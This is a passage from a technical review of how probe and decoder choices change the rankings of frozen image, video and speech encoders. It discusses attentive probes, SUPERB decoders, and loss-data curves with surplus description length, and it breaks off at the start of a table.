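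| MAE | ViT-B | 67.7 | 75.6 | 7.9 |
| DiT | DiT-XL | 32.7* | 57.0 | 24.3 |

The gains fit the explanation about patches. Encoders whose pretraining trains a summary vector gain little, while those trained only on patches usually gain much more. In another of the paper's experiments, replacing one query's weights with equal weights also reduced accuracy more when that query had focused on the object, so the probe does seem to benefit from finding the right patches.

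As the paper also notes, efficient probing changes the relative ranking of some encoders, with MAE passing BYOL and CAPI passing CLIP. However, the ranking as a whole hardly changes. Across all 19 encoders, Spearman's correlation between the linear and efficient probing scores is 0.98. Seven of the 170 pairs that don't tie under the linear probe reverse order. DINOv3 stays first, and DiT stays last despite having the largest gain.

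Six of the seven reversals also have margins of half a point or less under efficient probing. MAE's ViT-B trails BYOL by 6.6 points under linear probing but leads by 0.5 under efficient probing. CAPI goes from 0.8 behind CLIP to 0.2 ahead, and SigLIP goes from 1.1 behind DINOv2 to 0.5 ahead. With 50,000 test images, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of images alone. In the seventh reversal, MAE's ViT-L goes from 1.3 points behind DINO's ViT-B to 1.5 ahead.

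Training choices can matter more than the sample of images. When *Attention, Please!* inserted a value matrix between MAE's averaged patches and the classifier, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. One linear layer can compute anything that two in a row can, so the 1.3-point gain presumably comes from easier training. Training length also matters. Efficient probing on MAE's ViT-B reached only 60.0% after 10 passes through the data, well below BYOL's linear score, and took the full 90 passes to reach 75.6%. The other eleven encoders in that test had about 98% or more of their final accuracy after 10 passes.

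The encoders in these pairs also differ in more than their pretraining method. BYOL uses a convolutional network, while MAE uses a transformer. CLIP was trained on captioned web images, while CAPI was trained on ImageNet, the dataset used for the test. The reversals still matter to someone choosing between two encoders, but these differences make it hard to attribute them to masked pretraining. SigLIP's low linear score may also reflect the probe's input, because its pretraining builds a summary with an attention layer but the linear probe used a plain average of the patches.

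The fairest comparison between the two kinds of pretraining is MAE against DINO, both with ViT-B and both pretrained on ImageNet. DINO leads by 9.6 points under a linear probe but only 2.2 under efficient probing. iBOT's lead over MAE likewise shrinks from 11.0 points to 3.6. A linear probe therefore greatly exaggerates MAE's disadvantage at this size, though MAE trails both models under either probe.

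Comparing layers of one encoder keeps the architecture and data the same. In MAE's ViT-B, a linear probe does better on layer 12 than on layer 10 (67.7% against 66.2%), while efficient probing does slightly better on layer 10 (75.9% against 75.6%). With efficient probing, layer 6 of the 12 scores 69.6%, which is higher than the linear probe's score on layer 12.

### Positional noise and some wider reversals

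Another possible reason for the poor linear scores of masked encoders is that their patch vectors contain a lot of irrelevant information. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*. They split the patch vectors into principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, and compared how each component responded to real photographs and to synthetic images of random noise. A component that responds the same way to both carries no information about what is in the picture. Using the same threshold for all encoders, they found at least two such components in every encoder that used masking and none in DINO or a supervised encoder. The strongest recorded whether a patch was on the left or right, or at the top or bottom.

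Their correction subtracts these components from every patch vector. It helps methods that use the vectors as they are. With a k-NN classifier over patches, MAE's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.3% to 60.6%. But the correction changed the accuracy of trained probes by at most 0.08 points for linear probes and 0.10 for attentive ones. These changes may just be variation between training runs, because retraining the attentive probe on DINO's vectors, which the correction leaves unchanged, moved its score by 0.06 points.

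This is to be expected, because the correction is linear and a probe can build it into its first layer. Averaging also helps, because a component that depends only on position has the same average in every image, and the classifier's offset can cancel it. So although positional noise can lower an encoder's k-NN score, it doesn't explain why masked encoders do badly under a linear probe.

Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues scored seven encoders with trained linear and attentive probes, and their uncorrected results show much wider ranking reversals than those in *Attention, Please!*. The linear probe used the plain average of the patch vectors, while the attentive probe used a weighted average, with weights set by a small MLP.

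| Encoder | Backbone | Linear on average (%) | Attentive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | ViT-B | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| DINOv3 | ViT-B | 76.8 | 83.4 |
| I-JEPA | ViT-H | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| iBOT | ViT-B | 72.9 | 79.1 |
| DINO | ViT-B | 66.4 | 72.6 |
| CAPI | ViT-L | 63.1 | 81.8 |
| MAE | ViT-B | 50.6 | 67.8 |

CAPI ranks sixth of the seven encoders under the linear probe and third under the attentive probe, passing I-JEPA, iBOT and DINO. It trails I-JEPA by 11.9 points under the linear probe and leads it by 4.1 under the attentive probe, and sampling error can't explain margins this wide. Four of the 21 pairs of encoders change order between the probes, and the rank correlation is 0.75.

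The reversal might, however, depend on the choice of linear probe. *Attention, Please!* reports a linear score of 81.5% for CAPI from its class token, 18 points higher than the score from averaged patches here. On that measure, CAPI is ahead of iBOT (78.7%) and DINO (77.3%) even without an attentive probe. For those two pairs, then, the reversal depends on using the patch average in the linear probe.

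Probe training may also contribute. For averaged patches from MAE's ViT-B, the two studies report linear scores of 66.7% and 50.6%. Both nominally use the same input and probe family, so the lower score is probably well below what a linear probe can achieve. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues trained a single linear layer with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. *Attention, Please!* mostly used LARS, an optimiser designed for large batches, and He and colleagues also normalised the features first because their scale varies between models. Marks and colleagues found that normalising helped masked encoders most. If CAPI's linear probe was similarly undertrained, some of CAPI's 18.7-point gain comes from a poor baseline.

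### Attentive probes for video

Video encoders output even more vectors per input, and attentive probing is now common for them. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) used it for V-JEPA, which is trained to predict the representations of large hidden regions of a video. Their paper, *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, argues that this objective gives no particular reason for classes to be linearly separable. Their probe has a cross-attention layer with one learned query, followed by a two-layer MLP and a linear classifier.

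Replacing average pooling with attentive pooling raised V-JEPA's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.7% on Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions, and from 50.1% to 66.2% on Something-Something-v2, where the classes depend on motion. Image encoders also gained. DINOv2 had a published linear score of 78.4% on Kinetics-400, and Bardes and colleagues got 83.4% from it with an attentive probe. The best V-JEPA model scored 82.0% with the same kind of probe, 1.4 points below DINOv2, but it would have appeared to win by 3.6 points if they had compared it with DINOv2's published linear score.

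The ranking of two encoders under attentive probes can reverse after full fine-tuning. Hiera, a video encoder that learns by reconstructing pixels, scored 5.3 points below a V-JEPA model of similar size on Kinetics-400 with attentive probes, but 1.7 points above it after full fine-tuning. The size of the attentive probe also affects the score. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) compared probes with one and four layers on six classification tasks. The larger probe added 1.4 points on average for a ViT-L encoder and 1.0 for the much larger ViT-g. The 0.4-point difference between these gains is small, but it is bigger than several of the margins that decide rankings on ImageNet.

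### A reversal with the same data and architecture

The clearest reversal comes from two encoders that differ only in their training objective. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained two ViT-B image encoders from scratch on the same 12 million captioned images. One learned only to match images with captions, while the other, CoRe, also had to support generating images and captions from its representations. The researchers then froze both encoders and trained probes on the ADE20K dataset for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel.

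CoRe was 5.45 points behind with a linear probe and 1.49 behind with an MLP probe, but 1.18 ahead with an attentive probe. The interval for that lead, 0.53 to 1.89, excludes zero. The two encoders' capacity curves therefore cross between the MLP and the attentive probe. Sui and colleagues think that generation makes an encoder retain more detail, while matching captions organises the content so that simple probes can use it.

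The explanation about summary vectors doesn't apply here, because a segmentation probe needs the patch vectors with or without attention. CoRe's extra information seems to be in the patches but in a form that a linear probe can't use, much like the two bits in the XOR example. The reversal is also specific to segmentation. On ImageNet classification, CoRe already led with a linear probe, by 73.5% to 72.3%.

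## Speech encoders under two sets of decoders

Image probes mostly differ in how they combine patches. Speech probes, which speech researchers usually call decoders, can differ in many more ways because they may have to turn an encoder's long sequence of vectors into a transcript, a speaker's identity or an emotion. To test how much the choice of decoder affects rankings, Zaiem and colleagues scored nine frozen encoders on seven tasks, first with the kinds of decoder used in SUPERB, the field's main benchmark, and then with different ones. The ranking barely changed on one task, but on two others the new ranking bore little resemblance to the old one.

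### SUPERB's default decoders

SUPERB covers 15 speech tasks and fixes one procedure for each. To recognise an emotion, an intent or a keyword, it uses a linear probe on the average of the encoder's vectors. To transcribe speech, it trains a two-layer BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sequence forwards and backwards. To decide whether two recordings have the same speaker, it trains an x-vector network, which compresses each recording into one vector, and measures how similar the two vectors are. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* that any improvement should come from the encoder if the decoder is fixed, and that a light decoder lets a lab run every task on a single GPU.

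Nearly all of these decoders read every layer of the encoder. If R₁ to R_N are the outputs of its N layers, the decoder receives

R = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ,

where the weights wᵢ can't be negative and add up to 1. Training sets them separately for each task, along with the rest of the decoder. The effect can be very large. With only the last layer of the encoder wav2vec 2.0 Base, Yang and colleagues got a phoneme error rate of 28.4%, and with learned weights they got 5.7%.

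Yang and colleagues accept that SUPERB's rankings hold only for its own decoders. They think scoring every encoder with several decoders would take too many resources.

### Nine encoders and seven tasks

Zaiem and colleagues tested nine speech encoders. Eight are the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec. The Base versions have about 95 million parameters and the Large versions about 315 million. The ninth, DistilHuBERT, is a compressed version of HuBERT Base with 23.5 million parameters.

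Four of the tasks are speech recognition in read English (LibriSpeech), spontaneous English conversation (Buckeye), Welsh and Basque. The others are speaker verification, recognition of four emotions, and intent classification, which sorts commands to a home assistant into 18 types such as "calendar" or "alarm". The table gives each decoder's size in millions of parameters on a Base encoder and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

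| Task | SUPERB-style decoder | Replacement | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | BiLSTM, 39.9 | Conformer, 11.2 | 0.97 |
| Speaker verification | x-vector, 7.0 | ECAPA-TDNN, 9.2 | 0.75 |
| Intent | average + linear, 0.014 | BiLSTM + linear, 42 | 0.66 |
| Welsh | BiLSTM, 40.3 | dense network, 1.9 | 0.62 |
| Buckeye | BiLSTM, 39.9 | ContextNet, 32.4 | 0.56 |
| Emotion | average + linear, 0.003 | ECAPA-TDNN, 7.3 | 0.22 |
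| Basque | BiLSTM, 40.3 | dense network, 1.9 | 0.15 |

ContextNet is a convolutional network for speech recognition. ECAPA-TDNN combines convolutions over time with attention.

The replacement decoder has more parameters than the original on only three of the seven tasks. For Welsh and Basque, it is a two-layer dense network about a twentieth of the BiLSTM's size, so these two tasks show how shrinking the probe affects a ranking. The smaller network predicts letters from one 20-millisecond vector at a time and can't combine neighbouring vectors. The average word error rate rose from 51% to 75% in Welsh and from 45% to 69% in Basque.

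The Basque coefficient depends heavily on one encoder, Wav2vec 2.0 Large, which had the lowest error with the BiLSTM (38.0%) and the highest with the dense network (78.5%). The correlation among the other eight encoders is 0.64. Five of those eight were within 0.8 points of each other with the BiLSTM, so their order with that decoder means little.

On Buckeye, switching from the BiLSTM decoder to ContextNet lowered the error of all four HuBERT and WavLM encoders and raised it for the other five. WavLM Large moved from fourth place to first. These scores come from decoders running without a language model, which steers the output towards likely sequences of words. When Zaiem and colleagues added one, WavLM Large came first with both decoders, and the correlation between the two rankings, computed from their published error rates, was 0.92. The language model cut HuBERT Base's error with the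 BiLSTM from 45.5% to 26.5%. Much of the disagreement on Buckeye therefore seems to come from how well each decoder learned English spelling from 9.5 hours of speech, and less from what the encoders contain.

### Recomputing the emotion result

For emotion recognition, the paper's table lists a Pearson correlation of 0.22 and a Spearman correlation of 0.34, but calculating them from the published accuracies gives a Pearson correlation of 0.34 and a Spearman correlation of 0.22.

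| Encoder | Linear (%) | ECAPA-TDNN (%) | Linear rank | ECAPA rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 75.3 | 77.4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| HuBERT Large | 71.3 | 71.5 | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 69.3 | 68.4 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| HuBERT Base | 67.5 | 78.2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| WavLM Base+ | 67.1 | 72.6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 66.4 | 73.2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| DistilHuBERT | 65.0 | 72.4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
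| data2vec Large | 64.1 | 71.3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| data2vec Base | 63.0 | 72.0 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 94, so Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 94) / (9 × 80) = 0.22.

Pearson's coefficient uses the accuracies themselves. Subtract each column's mean (67.7 and 73.0), multiply the two deviations for each encoder and add up the products, which gives 32.1. The squared deviations add up to 117.7 for the linear decoder and 74.3 for ECAPA-TDNN, so

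r = 32.1 / √(117.7 × 74.3) = 0.34.

What agreement there is comes from WavLM Large, which does well with both decoders. Among the other eight encoders, Spearman's coefficient is −0.05.

### Large encoders lose much of their lead

*Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on the same experiments, reports that Large encoders "almost always" beat their Base versions with the SUPERB-style decoders. They often don't with the replacement decoders. The table shows the Large version's accuracy minus the Base version's, in percentage points.

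| Pair | Intent, linear | Intent, BiLSTM | Emotion, linear | Emotion, ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | −4.8 |
| HuBERT | 16.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | −6.7 |
| WavLM | 20.9 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| data2vec | 12.9 | 6.5 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Mean | 14.23 | 3.28 | 4.00 | −1.85 |

On intent, every Large encoder still beats its Base version, but the average lead shrinks from 14.23 points to 3.28. On emotion, three of the four Large encoders fall behind their Base versions, although data2vec's margin of 0.7 points is too small to mean much.

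The smallest encoder gains even more on speaker verification, which is scored by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. DistilHuBERT with ECAPA-TDNN reached 2.85%, slightly better than WavLM Large with x-vectors (2.98%), and needed 249 billion operations per batch instead of 881 billion. A small decoder leaves more of the processing to the encoder. Zaiem and colleagues conclude that very small decoders may be pushing developers to build unnecessarily large encoders.

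Encoder size may not be the whole explanation, because most of the pairs also differ in pretraining data. In Yang and colleagues' list of the standard versions, the Base encoders of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec were pretrained on 960 hours of audiobooks, and the Large ones on 60,000 hours. WavLM Base+ and WavLM Large were pretrained on the same 94,000 hours, and they were the only pair whose order on the emotion task stayed the same when the decoder changed. One pair is not enough to tell whether larger encoders did better with the linear decoder because of their size or because of something about their pretraining data.

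### Which layers the decoders use

Zaiem and colleagues propose that larger decoders can use information from more of the encoder's layers. For emotion and intent, the linear decoders put nearly all their weight on layers above the ninth in the Base encoders. For emotion, the ECAPA-TDNN decoder spread its weight more widely across layers, though with data2vec it relied mainly on the first two. For speaker verification, both decoders gave the most weight to low layers.

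Layer weights alone are weak evidence of how useful each layer is. Yang and colleagues tested individual layers separately and found that the correlation between performance and learned weight was only 0.37 for emotion and 0.49 for speaker identification. The weights also compensate for differences in scale, so a layer with very small values may get a large weight even if it contains little useful information.

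Zaiem and colleagues also ran a more direct test on emotion. They froze the layer weights learned with one decoder and trained the other decoder on the resulting mixture of layers.

| Accuracy (%) | data2vec Base | data2vec Large | WavLM Base | WavLM Large | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder, its own weights | 63.0 | 64.0 | 67.8 | 75.3 | 67.5 |
| Linear decoder, ECAPA-TDNN's weights | 63.0 | 63.9 | 67.9 | 75.3 | 67.5 |
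| ECAPA-TDNN, linear decoder's weights | 62.6 | 67.9 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 68.6 |
| ECAPA-TDNN, its own weights | 72.1 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

Changing only the layers did not help the linear decoder. Changing only the decoder added about one point on average but made WavLM Large worse. Changing both added almost six points. The lower layers therefore seem to contain information about emotion that ECAPA-TDNN can use but a linear layer on averaged vectors can't.

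The choice of layers helps explain one of the reversals. When ECAPA-TDNN uses the layers selected for the linear decoder, data2vec Large still beats data2vec Base by 5.3 points. Base moves ahead only when ECAPA-TDNN uses layers selected for it. The experiment covers one task and two encoder families, and data2vec Base accounts for half of the total gain from changing layers.

### New datasets and plain spectrograms

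Researchers often worry that larger decoders overfit the small labelled dataset and generalise badly. Zaiem and colleagues checked this by testing some of their trained systems on other datasets without further training.

| Test set | SUPERB-style decoder | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, acted English (CREMA-D), accuracy | 46.4% | 49.4% |
| Emotion, non-English (ASVP-ESD), accuracy | 21.0% | 32.2% |
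| Speaker verification, Chinese speech, error | 19.3% | 17.3% |
| Speaker verification, Chinese singing, error | 40.7% | 34.5% |

ECAPA-TDNN did better than the linear decoders on new data every time, so its advantage isn't just overfitting. But in speaker verification, it cut the average error by only 11% on Chinese speech and 15% on singing, compared with 46.5% on the original test set. When classifying emotion in non-English speech, the linear decoders scored below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four emotions. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that these decoders had relied on the words, because they used only high layers. These tests support using larger decoders in a working system, but they don't show whether a ranking made with ECAPA-TDNN predicts the ranking on new data better than one made with linear decoders.

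A powerful decoder might also get good results from any input. To check, Zaiem and colleagues replaced the encoders with mel spectrograms, which record the strength of each frequency band over time and involve no pretraining. On intent, spectrograms reached 12.6% accuracy with the linear decoder and 42.3% with the BiLSTM, compared with averages of 62.1% and 79.0% for the encoders. On emotion, the encoders' average lead over spectrograms fell from 19 points to 7 when ECAPA-TDNN replaced the linear decoder.

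On speaker verification, ECAPA-TDNN got an error of 3.41% from plain spectrograms, lower than eight of the nine encoders achieved with x-vectors. It even did worse with HuBERT Large and data2vec Base than with spectrograms. Zaiem and colleagues count these as the only cases where an encoder lost to spectrograms, but their results contain another: the Conformer on LibriSpeech had an error of 8.9% with spectrograms and 15.0% with DistilHuBERT. The encoders still provide most of the benefit on the other speech recognition tasks, where spectrograms gave word error rates between 54% and more than 100%. (Extra words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%.)

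### Why LibriSpeech hardly changes

On LibriSpeech's easier test set, switching the decoder from the BiLSTM to the Conformer reversed the order of only two pairs of encoders, and the encoders in each pair were never more than 0.12 points apart. Zaiem and colleagues then added ContextNet as a third decoder. On the harder test set, without a language model, the nine encoders ranked in the same order with all three decoders.

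The choice of decoders can't explain this stability, because the same change from the BiLSTM to ContextNet gave a correlation of 0.98 on LibriSpeech but 0.56 on Buckeye.

Zaiem and colleagues suggest that the encoders may be overfitting to LibriSpeech, since developers routinely use it for both pretraining and evaluation. All nine encoders in Yang and colleagues' list were pretrained on LibriSpeech or the larger audiobook collection Libri-Light. If this familiarity explains why the LibriSpeech ranking is the most stable, that ranking is also the least informative about unfamiliar speech.

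The amount of labeled data could also be the reason. The LibriSpeech decoders trained on 100 hours of transcribed speech, about ten times as much as the Buckeye decoders. The encoders' error rates are also proportionally further apart on LibriSpeech, where the Large encoders are below 4%, the Base encoders are between 5% and 6.3%, and DistilHuBERT is at 14%. The Buckeye results with a language model fit the labeled-data explanation better, because the rankings came to agree without any change to the encoders' pretraining. Training the same decoders on ten hours of LibriSpeech, or on 100 hours of conversation, would help separate the two explanations.

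### The case for larger decoders

Zaiem and colleagues recommend larger decoders for benchmarks. They argue that these give better results, let small encoders catch up with large ones, use more of the encoder's layers and generalise at least as well. These are good reasons to use a larger decoder in a product but weaker reasons to rank encoders with one, because a ranking made with ECAPA-TDNN is as specific to that decoder as SUPERB's ranking is to its own decoders.

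The experiments also don't isolate the effect of decoder size. Moving from a linear layer to ECAPA-TDNN adds hidden layers, attention and access to the order of events. On speaker verification, this change nearly halved the average error, although the new decoder had only about 30% more parameters. On LibriSpeech, the BiLSTM outperformed the Conformer with every encoder, but the Conformer is a different kind of network as well as having fewer parameters. Varying the width of a single design would be a cleaner test of capacity.

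With only nine encoders, the coefficients are also noisy. If the nine were a random sample of encoders, a rough 95% interval would run from −0.5 to 0.8 for emotion and from 0.2 to 0.9 for speaker verification. LibriSpeech's interval, 0.86 to 0.99, lies above emotion's, but the tasks in between cannot be ordered with confidence.

Training settings can also reverse a ranking with the same decoder. Using SUPERB's linear decoder for speaker identification, Yang and colleagues found that wav2vec 2.0 Base beat HuBERT Base by 5.1 points at a learning rate of 0.001 but lost by 6.7 points at 0.01. Training settings could also explain some of the reversals between decoders.

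Removing the decoder didn't solve the problem. Zaiem and colleagues tried the ABX test, which checks whether, out of three snippets of speech, the two with the same sounds have the most similar representations. They also compared speakers by the similarity of their representations. HuBERT Large came first on both tests, but seventh on Buckeye with ContextNet and last on speaker verification with ECAPA-TDNN. The ABX and ContextNet rankings of the nine encoders have a correlation of 0.37 when computed from the published ranks, though the paper gives 0.48. The corresponding correlation for speakers is −0.02.

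### Other speech and audio benchmarks

By contrast, the earlier *SUPERB-SG* paper (Tsai, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that its method was robust to changes in decoder architecture and in the amount of data. *SUPERB-SG* added five tasks to SUPERB, including translation and voice conversion.

Many researchers still use SUPERB's fixed decoders. *SPEAR* (2025) reports that its Large speech encoder beats WavLM Large on 12 of SUPERB's 15 tasks. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) follows the default settings on four tasks and combines the results into one score. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) uses SUPERB to evaluate the early layers of multimodal language models. Some groups choose their own decoders, as in *HARNESS* (2026), which uses convolutions and attention to recognise Arabic dialects and emotions.

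The multilingual version of SUPERB did change its design. In *ML-SUPERB 2.0*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected to relying on one small decoder and added six larger ones, with 91 to 100 million trainable parameters. They compared the encoders XLS-R and MMS on 122 languages. MMS had the lower character error rate with five of the seven decoders, and XLS-R with the other two. But six of the seven margins were 0.4 points or less, so the only clear result is XLS-R's 2.2-point lead with the E-Branchformer decoder.

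The ranking of two encoders can also stay the same when each works best with a different decoder. In *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection*, Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026) combined two frozen encoders with two decoders and tested them on five datasets of real and fake speech. Outside the training dataset, XEUS always did better with an attentive decoder called MHFA, while XLSR-53 did as well or better with AASIST, which uses graph attention. On one dataset, the gap between the encoders was 24 points with MHFA and 11 with AASIST. XEUS had the lower average error in all ten comparisons. They trained each system three times, and the error for XLSR-53 with MHFA on familiar data was 10%, 14% and 41%, so a ranking from a single training run could easily be wrong.

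Other recent studies have found clear reversals. *GSLM2* (2026) compared encoders on two tests. One measures how well an encoder's own speech units match phonemes and needs no trained decoder, while the other uses SUPERB's phoneme recogniser. The rankings reversed between the two tests. On SUPERB, DinoSR had the lowest error (3.66%), followed by SpidR 2.0 (4.34%) and SpidR (5.17%).

The closest parallel to the emotion result comes from general audio. In *BAT*, Ghaffari, Rauch and colleagues (2026) scored four encoders on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. Their probe, convex gated probing, learns a weight for every layer and compares each patch of the spectrogram with 10,000 learned patterns before a linear classifier classifies the result. The table gives mean average precision (higher is better). "Layers" is a linear probe with learned layer weights, and "patterns" uses learned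 patterns on the last layer only.

| Encoder | Linear | Layers | Patterns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEATs | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 41.9 |
| BAT | 31.2 | 36.0 | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| EAT | 27.3 | 35.4 | 39.1 | 43.0 |
| SSLAM | 27.0 | 33.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |

BEATs drops from first place to last. Either change alone is enough to produce the new order, so a linear probe can produce it if it has access to all the layers. That fits Zaiem and colleagues' finding that access to layers matters, although the linear decoder in their experiment gained nothing from different layers.

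Full fine-tuning also puts BAT first and BEATs last, which supports the richer probe's ranking. But Ghaffari and colleagues used convex gated probing to choose between designs at each step of developing BAT, so some of BAT's lead on that probe may come from this selection. EAT and SSLAM also overtook BEATs, without that advantage.

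## How the number of labels changes the order

The speech rankings agreed across decoders trained on 100 hours of transcripts, but not across decoders trained on about ten. The number of labels can affect a ranking in two ways. A larger probe can express more functions but needs more labels to find a good one, so the best probe depends on how many labels there are. Even with the same probe, one representation may let it learn from fewer labels while another lets it reach a lower loss when there are many.

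### Larger probes need more labels

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained two probes on language models' hidden states, using between 32 and a million labels. One task was to tell true factual statements from false ones. The small probe was a logistic regression on one layer's vector for the last token. The large probe used the hidden states from every layer at every token. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the small probe had 3,584 weights and the large probe had 100,352. On Qwen2.5-32B, the small probe had the lower error up to about 9,100 labels, and the large probe did better beyond that.

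The number of labels needed also depends on the encoder. With the large probe, the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its final error, while the largest needed only 240. The largest model also had the lowest final error. Wu and Wei's fitted curves for different model sizes therefore never cross, and adding labels shouldn't change the models' order within the family.

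Two other studies fit this pattern, though less directly. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, probed six language models for the misconception behind a wrong answer in mathematics. With 565 labelled examples, an MLP probe beat a linear probe in only one of 12 comparisons. On a second dataset with 15,384 examples, the MLP won all 12, by small margins. But the second task was to name the concept that a question tests, so label count may not be the only reason for the change. In *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*, cross-validation set the width of a hand-designed representation of mouse behaviour to 32 numbers per video frame with two or four labelled videos, and to 128 with eight or more.

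### The loss-data curve

Whitney and colleagues put the usual ways of scoring a representation on one plot. Fix a representation φ and a method of training the probe. Let L(φ, n) be the expected loss on new data after training on n labelled examples, averaged over which examples happen to be drawn. The loss-data curve plots L(φ, n) against n, and three common scores can be read from it:

- Validation loss is the height of the curve at one n. (Validation accuracy is the same idea with a different measure of error.)
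- Description length is the area under the curve up to n, or L(φ, 1) + L(φ, 2) + … + L(φ, n). This is roughly the cost of sending the labels one at a time and retraining the probe after each, a scheme called prequential coding.
- Mutual information (or usable information, for a restricted probe family) depends on the height that the curve approaches as n goes to infinity.

If two representations' loss curves cross as the number of labels grows, validation loss ranks them one way before the crossing and the opposite way after it. Description length switches its ranking at a larger number of labels, because it also includes the losses from when there were few labels. Mutual information depends only on the losses where labels are most plentiful.

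### Parity with many bits

Whitney and colleagues illustrate a crossing with a longer version of the XOR task. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. One representation is the label, flipped with some probability below one half, and the other is the raw string of bits.

With a flip probability of 0.2, as in the XOR example, the noisy label gives 80% accuracy however many examples the probe gets.

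With the raw bits, each labelled example gives an equation about the secret rule. For three bits, let sᵢ be 1 if the rule uses bit i and 0 if it doesn't. The input 110 with label 1 gives s₁ + s₂ = 1, with sums taken modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0). The input 010 with label 0 gives s₂ = 0, and 011 with label 1 gives s₂ + s₃ = 1. Together, these equations show that the rule uses the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, finds the rule for d bits once there are d independent equations.

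The improvement comes very suddenly. With 20 bits and k independent equations, a probe can work out the label for a fraction 2^(k−20) of all inputs and has to guess the rest. Its accuracy is

½ + ½ × 2^(k−20),

which is 52% after 15 independent equations, 75% after 19 and 100% after 20. Random examples are sometimes redundant, but the chance that 30 of them don't include 20 independent ones is below one in a thousand. So the noisy label is better with 15 examples and the raw bits are almost certainly better with 30.

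The ranking by description length switches slightly later. With the raw bits, each example that gives a new equation adds one bit, because its label was a pure guess, and redundant examples add nothing. The total is therefore 20 bits, however many labels follow. With the noisy label, every example adds 0.72 bits, so the total passes 20 bits at the 28th label.

The crossing point depends on the training method as well as the representation. An ordinary MLP trained by gradient descent would need far more examples than Gaussian elimination to learn a 20-bit parity, and it might not learn it at all.

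### Handwritten digits and parts of speech

The same thing happens with real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The first came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learned to compress each digit into eight numbers and reconstruct it. The second was the last hidden layer of a small network trained to classify the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and the third was the raw pixels. The second and third each have 784 numbers per image. The probe was always an MLP with two hidden layers of 512 units. The losses use natural logarithms, so assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a loss of 2.30.

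| Representation | Loss, 60 labels | Loss, 31,936 labels | Description length, 60 labels | Description length, 31,936 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.70 | 0.13 | 94 | 4,898 |
| CIFAR features | 0.88 | 0.05 | 123 | 2,165 |
| Pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 147 | 5,002 |

The VAE goes from the lowest validation loss to the highest as the number of labels grows, probably because its eight numbers are easy to learn from but leave out details that the probe could use with more labels. Description length still puts the VAE slightly ahead of pixels at 31,936 labels, because pixels did so badly with few labels. Someone who already has all the labels would do better with pixels.

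The second experiment used ELMo, a language model with three layers of representations, to predict parts of speech. With 461 labels, the validation losses for layers 0, 1 and 2 were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.87. With 474,838 labels, they were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.09. Layer 0 therefore falls from well ahead of layer 2 to well behind it as labels are added, and its rank by description length falls from first to last. This is probably because ELMo's layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence. A probe can learn each common word's usual part of speech from few labels, but it can't distinguish "run" as a noun from "run" as a verb in a particular sentence.

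The order can also change from one very small label budget to another. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) trained linear probes to recover two rotation angles from video frames. For one of the angles, four different methods ranked first at different points as the number of labelled frames rose from 5 to 100. Some of these changes may be due to chance. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026), which used only 37 images, one supervised encoder's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 across four probes (0.5 is chance), and the lowest was not significantly better than the scores from shuffled labels.

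### Fixing the loss instead of the number of labels

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε first and then measuring what it takes to reach it. Their simpler measure, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of labels that gets the expected loss down to the target:

εSC(φ) = min { n : L(φ, n) ≤ ε }.

The other, surplus description length, adds up the loss above the target:

SDL(φ) = Σ max(0, L(φ, i) − ε), with the sum over i = 1, 2, 3, …

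Surplus description length (SDL) is the area between the loss-data curve and a horizontal line at ε. Lower is better for both measures. If more labels never raise the expected loss, nothing is added to the area once the curve reaches ε, so SDL is finite for any representation that reaches it. A representation that never reaches ε gets an infinite value on both measures. In the parity example with ε = 0, the raw bits have an SDL of about 20 bits and the noisy label has an infinite SDL.

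The table shows the results for ε = 0.1 with the larger datasets.

| Representation | ε sample complexity | SDL |
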